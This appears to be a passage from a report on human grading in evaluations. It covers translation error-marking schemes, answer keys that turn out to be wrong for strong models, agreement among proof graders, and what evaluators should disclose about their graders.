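The professionals ranked the systems very differently from the crowd workers, and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. The two groups had used different methods, so this doesn't show whether training or the error-marking scheme made the difference. Freitag and colleagues therefore had professionals and crowd workers rate the translations on the same simple scale from 0 to 6. The professionals' ratings on this scale were closer to the error-marking results than the crowd workers' were. On this evidence, knowing how to translate mattered more than having a detailed scheme. No crowd workers marked errors, so the experiment can't show whether the scheme would have helped them catch up.

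Later schemes tried to keep error marking without requiring specialist training. In Error Span Annotation, which Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues introduced in 2024, graders mark errors as minor or major but don't name the type, then give the text an overall score from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first draws graders' attention to them before they score the text. Kocmi and colleagues found the method faster and cheaper than MQM, with results of similar quality, and WMT adopted it that year.

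The organisers' report on the 2025 campaign is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Graders can't rank systems on sentences that every system translates well, just as the 16 managers could hardly rank recommendations that nearly all of them liked.

### When the answer key is wrong

As AI systems improve, their answers are sometimes right where the human reference answers are wrong. TheoPhysEval, which Chandra and colleagues published in October 2026, consists of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of them. Several of its answers were first counted as wrong because they differed from the human solutions, but the model had found errors in those solutions.

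Agreement between graders doesn't reveal a faulty key, just as it didn't reveal the problem with the answer-only rubric for the stone problem. A few faulty keys matter more when the system is stronger. Suppose 4 of 100 answer keys are wrong, and a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong key. A model that gets 70 problems right will have about 33 answers marked wrong, of which about 3 are correct. A model that gets 98 right will have about 6 marked wrong, of which about 4 are correct. A mark of "wrong" is therefore nearly always sound for the weaker model, but for the stronger one it is more likely to result from a faulty key than from a wrong answer.

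An expert can catch some errors in an answer key by checking every answer that differs from it. This takes little work for strong models, because few of their answers differ, but it can raise a model's score and never lower it. A model that makes the same mistake as the author of the key still gets credit for it. An evaluator who wants an unbiased score also has to check a sample of the answers marked right.

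People who grade whole proofs can more easily notice a bad reference, because they read the argument. All three groups of proof graders could accept a proof that took a different route from the reference solution. The danger of a bad reference is greater when a model does the grading and researchers treat the human scores as the truth. GPT-5 matched the verdicts of Dekoninck and colleagues' judges 90.8% of the time. If 5% of those verdicts are wrong, a perfect grader would match only 95% of them, and GPT-5's error rate would be about 5%, the same as a human judge's. Gonzalez and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the proofs that their experts had failed. Most of these are probably the model's mistakes, but the experts may have been wrong to fail some of them, and only rereading the disputed proofs could show how many.

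### What evaluators should disclose

Readers can weigh human grades only if the evaluator explains who gave them and how. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers tests of whether AI models could help people cause chemical or biological harm. Under this standard, evaluators who use human graders should report who the graders were, how they were recruited, how they graded, how their grades were combined, and how much they agreed. Evaluators should also report how they wrote and checked the answer key or rubric.
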